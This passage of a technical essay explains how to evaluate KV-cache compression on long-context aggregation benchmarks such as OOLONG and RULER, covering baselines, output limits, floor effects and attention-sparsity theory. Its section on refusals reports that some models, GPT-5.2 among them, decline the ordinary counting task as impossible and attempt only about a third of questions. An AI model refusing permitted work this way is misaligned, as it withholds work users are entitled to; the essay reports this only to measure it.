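| 8K | 200 | 50 | 12 |
| 32K | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| 128K | 3,200 | 800 | 200 |

Each column has a fixed density, with length increasing down the column, and each row has a fixed length. The three cells with 200 items contain the same amount of evidence in increasingly long inputs, so a drop in score from the first to the last measures the effect of the extra text.

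An evaluator can make some items irrelevant without making them look different by limiting the question to certain dates or users, as some OOLONG questions do. This instruction has to come before the list, or the model's cache will still have to hold every item.

Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani (2024) ran this kind of comparison in *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs*, using a benchmark called HoloBench. They turned the rows of five databases into sentences, such as one giving a footballer's height, birthday and weight. They wrote 90 questions and paired each with a database query that gives the correct answer when run on the rows in the context. A test builder can therefore add rows and recompute the answer.

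In one setting, the relevant text stayed at 2K tokens while the context grew from 4K to 64K. In the other, half the context was always relevant, so the relevant text grew to 32K. The table splits each model's total loss at 64K into the part due to length alone and the part due to the extra evidence.

| Model | Score at 4K (2K relevant) | Score at 64K (2K relevant) | Score at 64K (32K relevant) | Lost to length | Lost to extra evidence |
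|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 52.0 | 37.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 36.0 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 64.0 | 44.8 | 30.2 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.2 | 53.0 | 48.2 | 13.2 | 4.8 |

Maekawa and colleagues conclude that the amount of information matters more than length, because scores fell further when half the text was relevant. But that larger drop includes the effect of length. When the two effects are separated, length lowered scores more than extra evidence did for 10 of their 14 models, and less for the other 4. I wouldn't expect the same split in newer models, but the comparison shows why a test needs both settings.

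### Use the same lengths for every model

A grid only helps if every model, and every compressed version of it, runs at the same lengths. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this case in *ATLAS*, which tests 26 models on inputs that double in length from 8K to 1M tokens. ATLAS covers eight abilities and tests aggregation with OOLONG-synth, which replaced RULER's aggregation tasks because the leading models had become too good at them.

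For each ability, Huang and colleagues combine the scores *s* at lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ into the average height of the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{\ell_n - \ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s_i + s_{i+1}}{2}$$

Of the 26 models, 20 changed position between the overall ranking for lengths up to 128K and the one for lengths up to 1M. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first up to 128K and Claude Opus 4.6 came first up to 1M, while GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth. Overall scores dropped by 24% on average between the two ranges, but the drop for individual models varied from 8.5% to 60.5%.

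The combined score mostly reflects performance at the longest lengths. Because the lengths double, the range from 512K to 1M makes up half of the 1M score, and the range from 8K to 16K makes up less than 1%. Huang and colleagues found that other weightings gave similar rankings, but a customer with 30K-token documents still needs the score at each length.

When an input is too long for a model's context window, they cut out the middle and score the answer anyway. That is reasonable for ranking products, but it's a problem for aggregation tasks, because a model can't count lines it never received. When testing a memory-saving method, it's better to stop at the longest input that the full-cache baseline can take.

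### Other ways to make the evidence grow

RULER's common-words task needs no labelling. According to *Learning how to Forget* (2026), which reuses the task, ten words appear 30 times each and all the others appear 3 times each. A system could lose a random half of the list and still find the ten words almost every time, because each would have about 15 occurrences left and no other word could have more than 3.

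*One ruler to measure them all* (2025) includes a harder version in which the common words appear 20 times and the others 10 times. If a random half of the list were lost, many of the other words would appear as often as some of the common ones. Narrowing the gap makes the test much more sensitive to lost tokens without making it longer.

Another approach is to link the facts in a chain. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this in its Ancestral Trace Challenge, which gives a model between 2 and 512 statements about family relationships, with no filler, and typically asks who someone's eldest known ancestor is. The paper reports the largest number of statements at which each model still answered at least half the questions correctly. This was 256 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for GPT-4.1 and only 4 for Qwen2.5-72B, which scored over 99% on finding facts in 128K tokens of text.

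Each statement added to the chain can also add a reasoning step, so the test is hard for reasons other than memory. All 512 statements take up only about 9,600 tokens, and even DeepSeek-R1 got just 15% right at that size. Filling 128K tokens would take roughly 7,000 statements, and if a model already fails with its full cache, the test can't show how much compressing the cache hurts it.

*SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about the titles, authors and references of full scientific articles, such as the highest number of authors on any article. As in HoloBench, database queries supply the answers. The average number of articles rises from 4.2 in a 64K context to 46.3 in a 1M context, so the evidence grows with length, but its density is low, since the facts fit into tables of about 2,000 tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 46.5% of the questions correctly when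 given 128K tokens of articles and 87.8% when given the tables instead. Running a model on the tables takes little compute and shows how much of the difficulty comes from finding the facts in the text.

SciTrek also shows two problems to watch for in automatically generated questions. The average correct answer grows from 6 words at 64K to 64 words at 1M, so longer inputs also require longer outputs. When people answered 120 of the questions from the tables, the majority answer matched the database's answer only 83% of the time. Some questions were ambiguous, which limits the score even a perfect model could get.

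Arithmetic problems allow the finest control. *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) generates school-style word problems from a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and lets testers set the number of calculations separately from the length of the text. It lengthens a problem by adding quantities that depend on the ones needed for the answer but aren't needed themselves, so the filler looks just like the evidence.

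GSM-Infinite shows why most of the input should matter by giving Llama-3.1-70B only the 2,048 tokens that a search tool judged most relevant. On RULER's variable-tracing task with 8K tokens, where the filler is unrelated text, the model scored 100% with the full input and up to 98.4% with the search results. On GSM-Infinite's own tasks, the search tool couldn't tell the filler from the evidence, and the model did far better with the full input. Any evaluator can run this check. If a search tool can pick out the evidence, an eviction method may be able to as well.

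GSM-Infinite is less suitable for measuring memory, because errors can come from the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also tested only up to 32K tokens, where the smaller models already failed almost completely.

### Test on real transcripts as well

All of these tests can be criticized for asking questions that nobody asks about such lists. OOLONG-real, the second part of OOLONG, addresses this by using transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand for years, and Bertsch and colleagues use these records as the answer key. Questions include the total number of rolls in an episode, the most common spell and the last spell each character cast. The inputs range from one episode (about 55K tokens) to 24 episodes (1.3M tokens).

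Counting is much harder here because one event can stretch over many lines, so a reader has to follow the conversation to count correctly. In one passage, players call out and correct a string of numbers, but there are only seven rolls. In another, a player redoes an attack after a mistake about the rules, and the two attempts count as one roll.

Most models scored about the same on OOLONG-synth and OOLONG-real at similar input lengths, which suggests that the synthetic scores aren't just a product of artificial data. For example, GPT-5 got 61.2 on OOLONG-synth at 64K and 58.7 on single episodes of OOLONG-real. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, with 13.2 on the synthetic part and 47.9 on the real one, so neither part can replace the other.

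With real transcripts, an evaluator can't set the density, narrow the margin between two spells or generate a thousand more episodes. OOLONG-synth is better for finding out what causes a failure, and OOLONG-real is better for checking whether the failure also happens on text people wrote or spoke for their own reasons.

### Couldn't a program just split the task up?

OOLONG-synth doesn't require a long context, because a program could send each line to a model for a label and count the labels in code. One could argue that a low score therefore only shows that someone chose the wrong method.

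*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers coding agents based on GPT-5 that split OOLONG-synth inputs of up to 4M tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read in one call. But splitting doesn't always help. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of Zhang and colleagues' recursive system, reports that the system raised DeepSeek-V3.2's OOLONG score from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. Both models scored lower with two levels of splitting than with one.

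Bertsch and colleagues accept that a program could split the task, but reply that the same is true of other tests, such as a needle test, which a program could solve by checking each sentence separately. They also say that many people upload a file and ask a question without dividing the work into steps. OOLONG-real is hard to split because a single roll may only make sense with the surrounding conversation. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower on one- and two-episode inputs when it had a search tool and code execution for up to five steps than when it read the transcripts directly.

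The needle comparison is the weakest part of this reply, since it could equally be an argument against needle tests. Whether the objection matters depends on what the test is for. A company whose data arrives as separate records should probably use code, and a poor OOLONG-synth score is little evidence about that product. For someone testing a method that uses a smaller cache, the separate items are an advantage, because the tester can know exactly which lines an answer needs and so find out which of them the method lost.

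### Check for shortcuts and shared lists

Before using a new test, it helps to run its questions without the input. A score above the random baseline means that a model can guess or remember some answers. Bertsch and colleagues did this for OOLONG-real by giving models the name of the episode but not the transcript. The best run got 6 of 100 questions right, and the correct answers looked like lucky guesses or common roll types.

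The next step is to run the full-cache model on a random tenth of the list and scale up its counts to match the full list. If the score barely drops, the questions can be answered without most of the input, however long it is. Sorting the results by question type usually shows which questions to replace.

The number of separate lists matters too. OOLONG-synth has 400 test questions at each length, but 25 questions share each list, so there are only 16 lists. If a compression method loses an important stretch of one list, many of the 25 answers for that list can go wrong together, which makes the results less certain than if each question had its own list.

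The number of distinct lists is easy to overlook when people use only part of the benchmark. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) uses 50 questions from one dataset at 131K tokens for its main OOLONG test, which means two lists under OOLONG's design. An evaluator with enough compute for the extra prefill should use more lists with fewer questions each. Asking 4 questions about each of 100 lists still gives 400 answers, but one unrepresentative list can affect only 4 of them.

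## Find out why the full-cache model fails first

A model with its full cache still gets many questions about long lists wrong. Suppose its OOLONG score drops from 46 to 40 after an evaluator compresses the cache. Compression may have lost lines needed for the answers, or the model may have reasoned for longer and hit its output limit more often. The evaluator can't tell which happened without first knowing why the full-cache model fails.

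### How far scores fall with length

Bertsch and colleagues ran 20 models on OOLONG. The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of them on the synthetic part.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.94 | 87.61 | 81.94 | 70.55 | 62.42 |
| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 84.45 | 76.12 | 61.24 | 46.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.29 | 69.80 | 64.32 | 53.47 | Over its limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 62.75 | 55.67 | 50.04 | 48.02 |
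| GPT-5.2 | 61.80 | 53.95 | 47.32 | 35.31 | 23.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.54 | 24.66 | 24.74 | 24.29 | 17.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.94 | 13.65 | 12.91 | 13.20 | 11.87 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of the 20 models to score above 50 at 128K tokens. Scores on the real transcripts also fell as the number of episodes grew. Gemini 3 Pro went from 64.7 on one episode to 54.1 on three, and GPT-5 went from 58.7 to 36.5.

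Later models hold up better on long lists, but the decline hasn't gone away. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on RULER and on newly generated OOLONG-synth questions:

| Test | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| OOLONG-synth | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| OOLONG-synth, random guessing | 22.6 | 22.5 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 16.1 |

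Each length had only 30 OOLONG questions, so each score has a standard error of about 9 points. The overall decline is clear, but the small rise at 160K is within the sampling error.

In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, on four new tasks that need facts from across a long input. It averaged 60% when reading the input directly, with task scores from 44% to 94%. GraphWalks requires a model to search a network written out as a long list of links. In Anthropic's own tests, as relayed by the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256K and 79.4 at 1M on the harder type of GraphWalks question.

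An evaluator will usually have to run the baseline at each length, because developers' launch documents don't always help and averages over many lengths are not much use. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, contains only one test, ProgramBench. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* reports that GPT-5 scored 59.22% when reading OOLONG-synth lists whole, but that average covers lists from 1K to 4M tokens, and the four longest of the 13 lengths exceed GPT-5's input limit.

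### Mistakes on single items

GPT-5 lost 39 points between 8K and 128K, and errors in labelling individual lines can't explain most of that decline. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to every item, so that a model only had to find the relevant lines and count them, the four models they tried gained between 0.79 and 10.9 points. The gains weren't consistently larger on longer lists, as they would be if labelling errors were adding up.

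Bertsch and colleagues ran a similar check on the *Critical Role* transcripts by adding facts about the game, such as the level of each spell. GPT-5 gained 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.6. The researchers conclude that the hard part is finding and combining the information.

Anyone with labelled items can repeat the label check. If the labels raise the score a lot, the items are too hard for the model, and the test is partly measuring classification.

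### Running out of room to answer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers limit how many tokens the models can write. On an aggregation task, the working can grow with the list. A 128K-token context holds about 3,200 of OOLONG's general-knowledge questions, so a limit of 16K output tokens would leave about five tokens per question, barely enough for a line number and a label.

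*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) uses a 16K output limit for most of its results, on inputs of 128K tokens or more. Frontier models do well on several of its easier tasks, but their scores drop sharply as the difficulty rises. The limit could cause some of that drop, and counting the cut-off responses would show how much.

In OOLONG the effect is large. At 256K, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer to 64.0% of the synthetic questions because it reached its limit while still reasoning. It therefore couldn't have scored above 36, even though the input filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro hit the limit on 45% of questions at 256K but on only 11.8% at 512K, and its score rose slightly, which could be mistaken for better handling of the longer lists. Bertsch and colleagues don't know what caused the shift.

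Output limits also explain why DeepSeek-R1 did so much worse on the synthetic lists than on the transcripts. The model tended to label every item before deciding which ones mattered. In a sample of 2,400 of its responses, 56.3% gave no answer and 75.7% broke off mid-sentence. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored zero at every length, even when allowed up to 256K output tokens, while the ordinary version scored 55.8 at 8K.

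An evaluator can count the responses that stop at the output limit, separately for the full-cache and compressed versions. If the full-cache version often reaches the limit, the evaluator can raise it or shorten the lists. Both versions need the same limit, because a method that makes a model reason for longer will otherwise lose points in a way that looks like forgetting.

### Refusals and answers in the wrong form

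Some models refuse the task, calling it impossible or impractical. GPT-5.2 scored far below the older GPT-5 on OOLONG-synth, and Bertsch and colleagues traced the gap to refusals. The last column below gives the product of their two figures for lists of 256K tokens.

| Model | Questions attempted | Correct among those attempted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
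| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 52.8% | 16.9% |

GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but it may have attempted only the easier ones, so this doesn't show that it is better at aggregation. Comparing the models on questions that both attempted would remove some of this bias. A compressed model may also refuse more or less often than its baseline, so an evaluator should report the share of questions attempted alongside the overall score.

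Formatting can produce an even more misleading result. *Think, But Don't Overthink* reports a score of 0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 reading OOLONG lists directly, but according to the paper's debugging notes, the model had found the answers and written long explanations instead of the short form the scoring program expected. Its higher score with the recursive system is therefore weak evidence about long-context ability. Reading 20 wrong answers by hand is usually enough to catch this problem.

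### More reasoning and search tools

If the baseline fails because it reasons too little, more reasoning should help. Bertsch and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in GPT-5-nano. High effort helped on short lists, but it made little difference beyond 64K and did slightly worse at 256K. They suspect that the model labels items one by one when it has room and changes its approach when it doesn't.

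At the same input length, Gemini 3 Pro's responses with longer reasoning were correct less often. Harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. But it does mean evaluators should use the same effort setting when comparing caches.

Giving the model search tools can show whether it struggles to locate evidence. On the real transcripts, GPT-5 with search tools scored about 43 on one episode and 28 on two, 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. Keyword search over single lines of dialogue is a poor way to find dice rolls, so a better agent might beat direct reading. But the result rules out simple search as a fix for the baseline.

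### Rival statements can hurt more than length

A longer input also contains more text that a model could mistake for the evidence. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separates the effect of this competing text from the effect of length in a retrieval task, using five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contains one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the code. Liu keeps the context length and the position of that sentence fixed and changes only the text around it.

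Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% accurate from 8K to 32K tokens when the filler was neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence). Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was made of other "secret code" sentences.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2K tokens, the five models were 97–100% accurate without such a sentence and 25–52% accurate with at least one. Sentences with the same wording about other places had almost no effect. Liu couldn't make the same comparison in longer contexts because the filler used only 51 place names and objects, so every context of 4K tokens or more contained at least one conflicting code for the river.

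The title claims more than this design can support. If the text gives two codes for the river, even a careful person could only guess which one is right. Liu measures loss as the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the correct code falls. A reader who considered every code equally likely would have a loss of 0.69 with two codes and 1.79 with six. Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses were 1.37 and 3.26, so about half of its loss comes from the ambiguity of the question. The experiment shows that contradictions hurt small models far more than neutral filler does, but it is weaker evidence about text that merely resembles the answer.

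*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) tests this more fairly by using real passages. It keeps the context length and the number of passages fixed, and swaps the passages that compete most with the evidence for others that compete less.

Longer inputs also hurt performance in some tasks. *Beyond Context Length* compared shorter and longer inputs across 6,550 questions. The longer inputs lowered scores by about 0.9 points more when the evidence was broad than when it was narrow, a small but statistically significant difference. When every line of an OOLONG list counts, the list has no neutral filler, so Liu's result for neutral text doesn't apply.

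Evaluators can still use the design by replacing the lines a question doesn't need with neutral text of the same length. If the baseline recovers, the similar lines caused the failure. The neutral text has to stay visible to the model. When Liu hid the filler from attention but kept the original token positions, accuracy at 32K fell to about 50%, from 96–99% with the filler visible. Liu attributes this to gaps in position that don't occur in training. Whitespace is also a poor filler. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 4K tokens of whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

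### When the baseline is too weak or too strong

If the full-cache baseline almost never answers correctly, a smaller cache can barely reduce accuracy. This floor effect can make a very destructive method look harmless. A regression is a question that the baseline gets right and the memory-saving version gets wrong, so a baseline with few correct answers leaves few possible regressions.

Guessing raises the floor above zero. Let *s* be the baseline's score, *g* the score from guessing, and *r* the share of genuinely worked-out answers that the method destroys. If the model guesses whenever it can't work out an answer, the expected drop is

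$$\text{drop} = r\,(s - g)$$

Suppose a method destroys a fifth of the worked-out answers and guessing scores 20. The table shows the drop an evaluator would see.

| Baseline score | Expected drop (points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1 |
| 50 | 6 |
| 80 | 12 |

With 400 questions, a score near 25 has a standard error of about 2 points, so the one-point drop would be too small to distinguish from noise. Comparing the two versions question by question reduces the noise, but it doesn't increase the number of questions that the model gets wrong only after compression. Llama-3-8B has this problem, scoring 27.5 on OOLONG-synth at 8K and 17.3 at 128K. Finding no loss after compressing its cache would be very little evidence that compression is harmless.

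Strict scoring can also reduce a baseline's score to zero. In one of Pham and colleagues' tasks, a model has to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest, and finding 14 scores the same as finding none. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0% across their four tasks when it read the input directly and 38.5% with the best agent software. Partial credit would give an evaluator more to compare.

A baseline can also be too strong for the test, which is called a ceiling effect. GPT-5.4 scored about 95 on RULER at both 10K and 320K, so RULER can't detect whatever is making its OOLONG-synth scores fall. A ceiling effect is less serious than a floor effect, because a drop from 95 to 80 would still be informative. But if the model scores 95 both with and without the method, the method may have damaged the memory without changing the answers.

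Liu's measurements show how that can happen. When nothing else was in the context, the five models gave the evidence sentence between 51% and 77% of the attention in selected heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until that share fell to about 35%, then rose steeply. A method could therefore lower the share considerably before accuracy on an easy test changed. Recording the probability of the correct answer, as well as whether the model answers correctly, can reveal damage earlier, though Liu's results are correlations and cover one small task.

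Some benchmarks have both problems, depending on the difficulty setting. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) has models follow a sequence of changes to variables at four levels of difficulty, from variables that get a value only once to variables that can swap values with each other. Frontier GPT, Claude and Gemini models do well on the two easiest levels, but their scores on the hardest fall to near zero as the sequences grow. The settings between these extremes are the useful ones for a memory test.

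### Choose lengths at which the baseline is good but not perfect

A workable rule is to test a memory-saving method at lengths where the full-cache baseline scores at least 30 points above guessing and no more than about 90. The exact cut-offs are a judgement, but the lower one leaves room for a loss to show, and the upper one makes it more likely that damage to the memory will affect the answers.

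On OOLONG-synth, where guessing scores about 20, this means baseline scores between 50 and 90. Gemma 4 31B qualifies at every length from 8K to 64K. It suits this kind of test because its parameters are public, so an outside evaluator can modify its cache. Llama-3-8B doesn't qualify at any length in the table. An evaluator could try it on lists of 1K to 4K tokens, but a stronger model would be better, since results on lists that short are weak evidence about long contexts.

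The order of the steps matters:

1. Run the full-cache baseline at doubling lengths, and count cut-off responses, refusals and badly formatted answers.
2. Fix the causes that have nothing to do with memory, for instance by raising the output limit or changing the instructions, and run the baseline again.
3. Choose the lengths that meet the rule before running the compressed version.
4. Compare the two versions on new lists at those lengths.

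Choosing a length because the baseline scored well on it favours lengths where the baseline got lucky. Comparing it with the compressed version on the same lists would count that luck as an advantage, so the comparison needs new lists.

If the product has to work at a length where the baseline scores below the range, the evaluator should still report that length, but as a failure of the model. A tie between the two versions at that length is not evidence that the method is safe.

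## Why a smaller memory can pass retrieval tests and fail aggregation tests

Suppose a memory-saving method preserves each item in a long list with probability 0.99, independently of the others. If a question depends on one item, that item survives 99% of the time. If it depends on 100 items, all of them survive only 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%, even though the method is equally reliable for each item.

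The table extends the calculation. Its last column is calculated with OOLONG's scoring rule for counts, assuming that each lost item lowers the count by one.

| Items the answer needs | Chance that all survive | Average number lost | Average score for a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 0.08 |

Needle tests are too coarse to measure how reliably a method must preserve each line to answer questions about long lists. About 3,200 OOLONG questions fill a 128K context. To get an exact count over them right half the time, a method would have to preserve each line with probability 99.98%. At that rate, a needle test would show about one extra failure in 4,600 trials. A method that preserved each line with probability 99% would score almost as well on needle tests but would practically never get the count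 right.

### What the calculation assumes

The 37% figure assumes that the method loses items independently. If it tends to lose neighbouring items together, the losses fall in fewer lists and more lists survive intact. In the extreme case, where it loses either all 100 items or none, the whole list survives 99% of the time. If it always loses exactly one item in every hundred, the whole list never survives. The method loses one item per list on average in all three cases, so a 99% survival rate for single items is compatible with any rate from 0% to 99% for the whole list.

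It also assumes that the answer has to be exact. A wrong count can still earn partial credit, as the last column shows, and missing one line would be unlikely to change the answer to a question about a 60–40 majority.

Finally, the calculation treats each item as either kept or lost, but a line in a KV cache has many tokens, and each token has separate entries in every layer. An eviction method may delete some of these and keep others. The entries of later tokens can also carry information about earlier ones, because attention has already mixed them. A model may therefore still be able to identify a line as spam after most of that line's entries are deleted. This makes compression less harmful than the calculation suggests, but the size of the difference has to be measured by testing.

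### How a method can win on needles and lose on lists

The calculation gives a needle and a list line the same survival rate, but real methods may treat them very differently. An eviction method can keep a needle because it is unusual. In a list of similar lines, none stands out, and a method with a small budget still has to drop some. Quantization drops nothing, so its errors may depend less on whether a line looks unusual.

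The rates below are invented to show how the ranking of two methods can reverse. For quantization, "survival" means the model can still read the item correctly.

| | Eviction | Quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate of a needle | 99.9% | 99% |
| Survival rate of a list line | 90% | 99% |
| Needle questions answered correctly | 99.9% | 99% |
| Average score for a count over 100 lines | 0.08 | 0.78 |

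Choosing the method with the better needle score would gain 0.9 points on the needle test and lose about 70 on the counts. How often real methods swap ranks between the two tests like this has to be measured.

### A few large weights can hold very little of the attention

*Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) shows that each step in a common argument for eviction can fail. Developers often argue that attention looks sparse, with high weights on a few tokens and low weights on the rest, so deleting the low-weight tokens seems safe.

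The tokens that look bright on an attention map can hold very little of the total weight. Suppose the scores that go into softmax follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, roughly as they do before a model is trained. In a 128K context, about a dozen tokens then get more than 25 times the average weight, but together they hold only about 0.3% of the total. Covering 90% of the weight takes 61% of the tokens, or about 80,000, which allows a compression of only 1.6 times.

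The share of tokens needed for 90% of the weight depends on the standard deviation σ of the scores:

$$\text{share} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \sigma\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share falls to 24% when σ = 2 and to 4% when σ = 3. Training tends to make attention more selective, so 61% is not typical of a trained model. In a small model that Yang and Li trained on books, the median share of tokens needed fell from 67% to 30% during training.

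For trained models, the number of tokens needed to cover most of the weight depends on how quickly the weights fall down the whole ranking. If the token ranked *j* has 1/*j*² of the top token's weight, six tokens hold 90% of the total however long the text is. If it has 1/√*j*, covering 90% takes about 81% of the tokens. Yang and Li prove that with a power steeper than 1/*j*, a fixed number of tokens is enough at any length, while with a shallower one, the number needed grows with the text. The weights plausibly fall steeply in a head that looks up one fact and slowly in a head that averages over a list.

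Models also differ in how many heads of each kind they have. In Yang and Li's measurements, the Llama models had many heads that attend mainly to the first tokens, while Qwen3 and GPT-OSS had more heads that spread their attention widely. The same memory budget could therefore hurt one model's performance much more than another's.

### A budget that works at 4K may not work at 128K

Yang and Li measured attention in five models at lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. In at least 96% of the heads they analysed, the number of large weights (those above a tenth of the largest) grew more slowly than the text. This seems to favour compression, because it suggests that the share of tokens needed shrinks as inputs get longer.

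They then tested whether a short text could predict the budget for a long one by fitting a curve to the ranked scores at 4K and using it to predict how many tokens would cover the target weight at 128K. They had decided beforehand to accept an error of up to 1.5 times. The prediction missed by more than that, because the top token's weight changes with length even when the number of large weights stays small.

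The sample included only Wikipedia articles. But if predictions based on plain articles are unreliable, there is little reason to trust a memory budget tuned on short documents for a product that will read long ones.

### What the deleted tokens would have added

Keeping 90% of the weight still doesn't guarantee an accurate output. The damage also depends on how the deleted values differ from the kept ones. If the method keeps a share *p* of the weight and softmax rescales the rest, the error is

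$$\text{error} = (1-p)\,(\text{average of kept values} - \text{average of deleted values})$$

Deleting the tokens does no harm when the two averages are equal, but it can do a lot of harm when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose 510 of 1,000 customer comments are complaints and 490 are praise, and a method deletes 100 of them. If 51 of the deleted comments are complaints, complaints are still the majority. If 65 are complaints, the remaining 900 comments contain 445 complaints and 455 items of praise, so praise becomes the majority even though the method deleted the same number of comments.

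This suggests a repair: storing the average of the deleted values alongside the kept tokens. Yang and Li show that this restores the output exactly for a single query whose weights are already known. But the next query will weight the deleted tokens differently, so the stored average is only an estimate. They tried to correct it by giving the model the exact total weight each new query would have put on the deleted tokens. This increased the output error, because the stored value was still averaged using the old weights.

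The same paper's compression method, CertKV, reserves one slot per head for such a summary. On RULER with half the cache, using that slot for a summary instead of one more real token raised scores by 0.1 points at 64K and 0.35 points at 128K, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence about summaries in general, because the answers to most RULER tasks depend on only a few passages.

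### Deleting tokens can make retrieval better

The last step in the argument goes from an accurate output to a good answer. Reproducing full attention is useful only if full attention gives what the task needs, and for retrieval it may not.

Yang and Li show this with a simplified model of one attention head. One planted token carries the useful value, and the other tokens have normally distributed scores and random values. The share of the right answer that comes from the planted token varies by task, from 100% in pure retrieval to zero in pure averaging.

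Suppose an attention head reads a 128K context in which the planted token scores 10 and the other scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Softmax gives the planted token about 22,000 times the weight of a token that scores 0, but the 131,000 other tokens together have about ten times its weight, so it gets only 9% of the attention. If the head keeps only the 64 highest-scoring tokens, the planted token gets 91%.

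The table gives the resulting errors, excluding random noise, as a fraction of the distance between the planted value and the average of the others.

| What the task needs | Full attention | Top 64 tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| The planted value | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| The average of the other values | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Dropping the tail removes noise from the retrieval task but removes the answer from the averaging task. A compressed model could therefore beat its own full-cache baseline on a needle test and fail on a list for the same reason. In this example, the two methods are equally good when half the answer comes from the planted token. In Yang and Li's simulations, with 1,500 trials per setting, the better method also changed at one half.

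They then tested whether the model could predict results on real tasks. They estimated the share of the answer that comes from planted-like tokens in retrieval and aggregation tasks, and checked whether this share predicted when full attention would beat top-*k* selection. The estimate varied between tasks, but the difference in accuracy did not change sign as predicted, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in the ordinary trained model they tested.

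That failure matters because it means the estimate can't be used to sort tasks into safe and unsafe ones. A real model has many heads and layers, and a loss in one head may not affect the answer. The planted-token result is a reason to test both retrieval and aggregation, but it doesn't predict the results.

A gain measured at moderate lengths can also disappear at longer ones. In a separate experiment, models trained to use sparse attention did better than ordinary models on inputs four and eight times as long as those in training, but had no clear advantage at 16 and 32 times.

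### Compressing a cache without knowing the question

Yang and Li's exact results apply to one query at a time, but a query-agnostic method has to choose what to keep before any query arrives. In *The risk of KV cache compression*, Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) work out how accurate such a method can be in the worst case. They measure error as the squared difference between an attention head's output with the full cache and with the compressed one, averaged over later queries.

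They compare against random sampling, which keeps tokens by chance, regardless of their content. Its error shrinks in proportion to the number of tokens kept. They prove that, if attention is sharp enough to single out individual tokens, no query-agnostic method can guarantee an error of a smaller order across all contexts and questions. This limit holds even when the method may keep half of the tokens. A method that knows the queries in advance can compress the same contexts without error.

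Suppose a staff directory has 1,000 entries and the cache has room for 500. If you know that the questions will be about the sales department, you can keep those entries and lose nothing you need. If you don't know, you still have to drop half of the directory, and someone could ask about the missing entries whichever ones you drop. Even a clever rule for choosing entries can't remove that risk, because nothing in the entries indicates which ones people will ask about.

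The theorem's condition on sharpness is realistic. For one token to match the combined weight of 2,047 others that all have the same score, it must score about 7.6 higher than they do. A model needs roughly this ability to find a needle in a long text, so the theorem applies to the models that do well on retrieval tests.

However, the theorem concerns only the worst combination of context and questions. It does not rule out a query-agnostic method that beats random sampling on ordinary documents. Haverbeck and colleagues say this should be possible when the context compresses well, as it does if a few needles attract nearly all future queries or if many tokens are near-duplicates. The context compresses badly if all tokens are distinct and any of them might be asked about. Even partial knowledge of the future questions helps, to the extent that it is accurate.

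The theorem also covers only one attention head and its output, so it doesn't directly predict how many points a model will lose on a task. It does shift the burden of proof onto anyone claiming that a method beats random sampling. When every line in a list matters equally, a method's preference for unusual sentences helps little, and random sampling has the advantage of not favouring any type of line.

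### Two experiments near the guessing level

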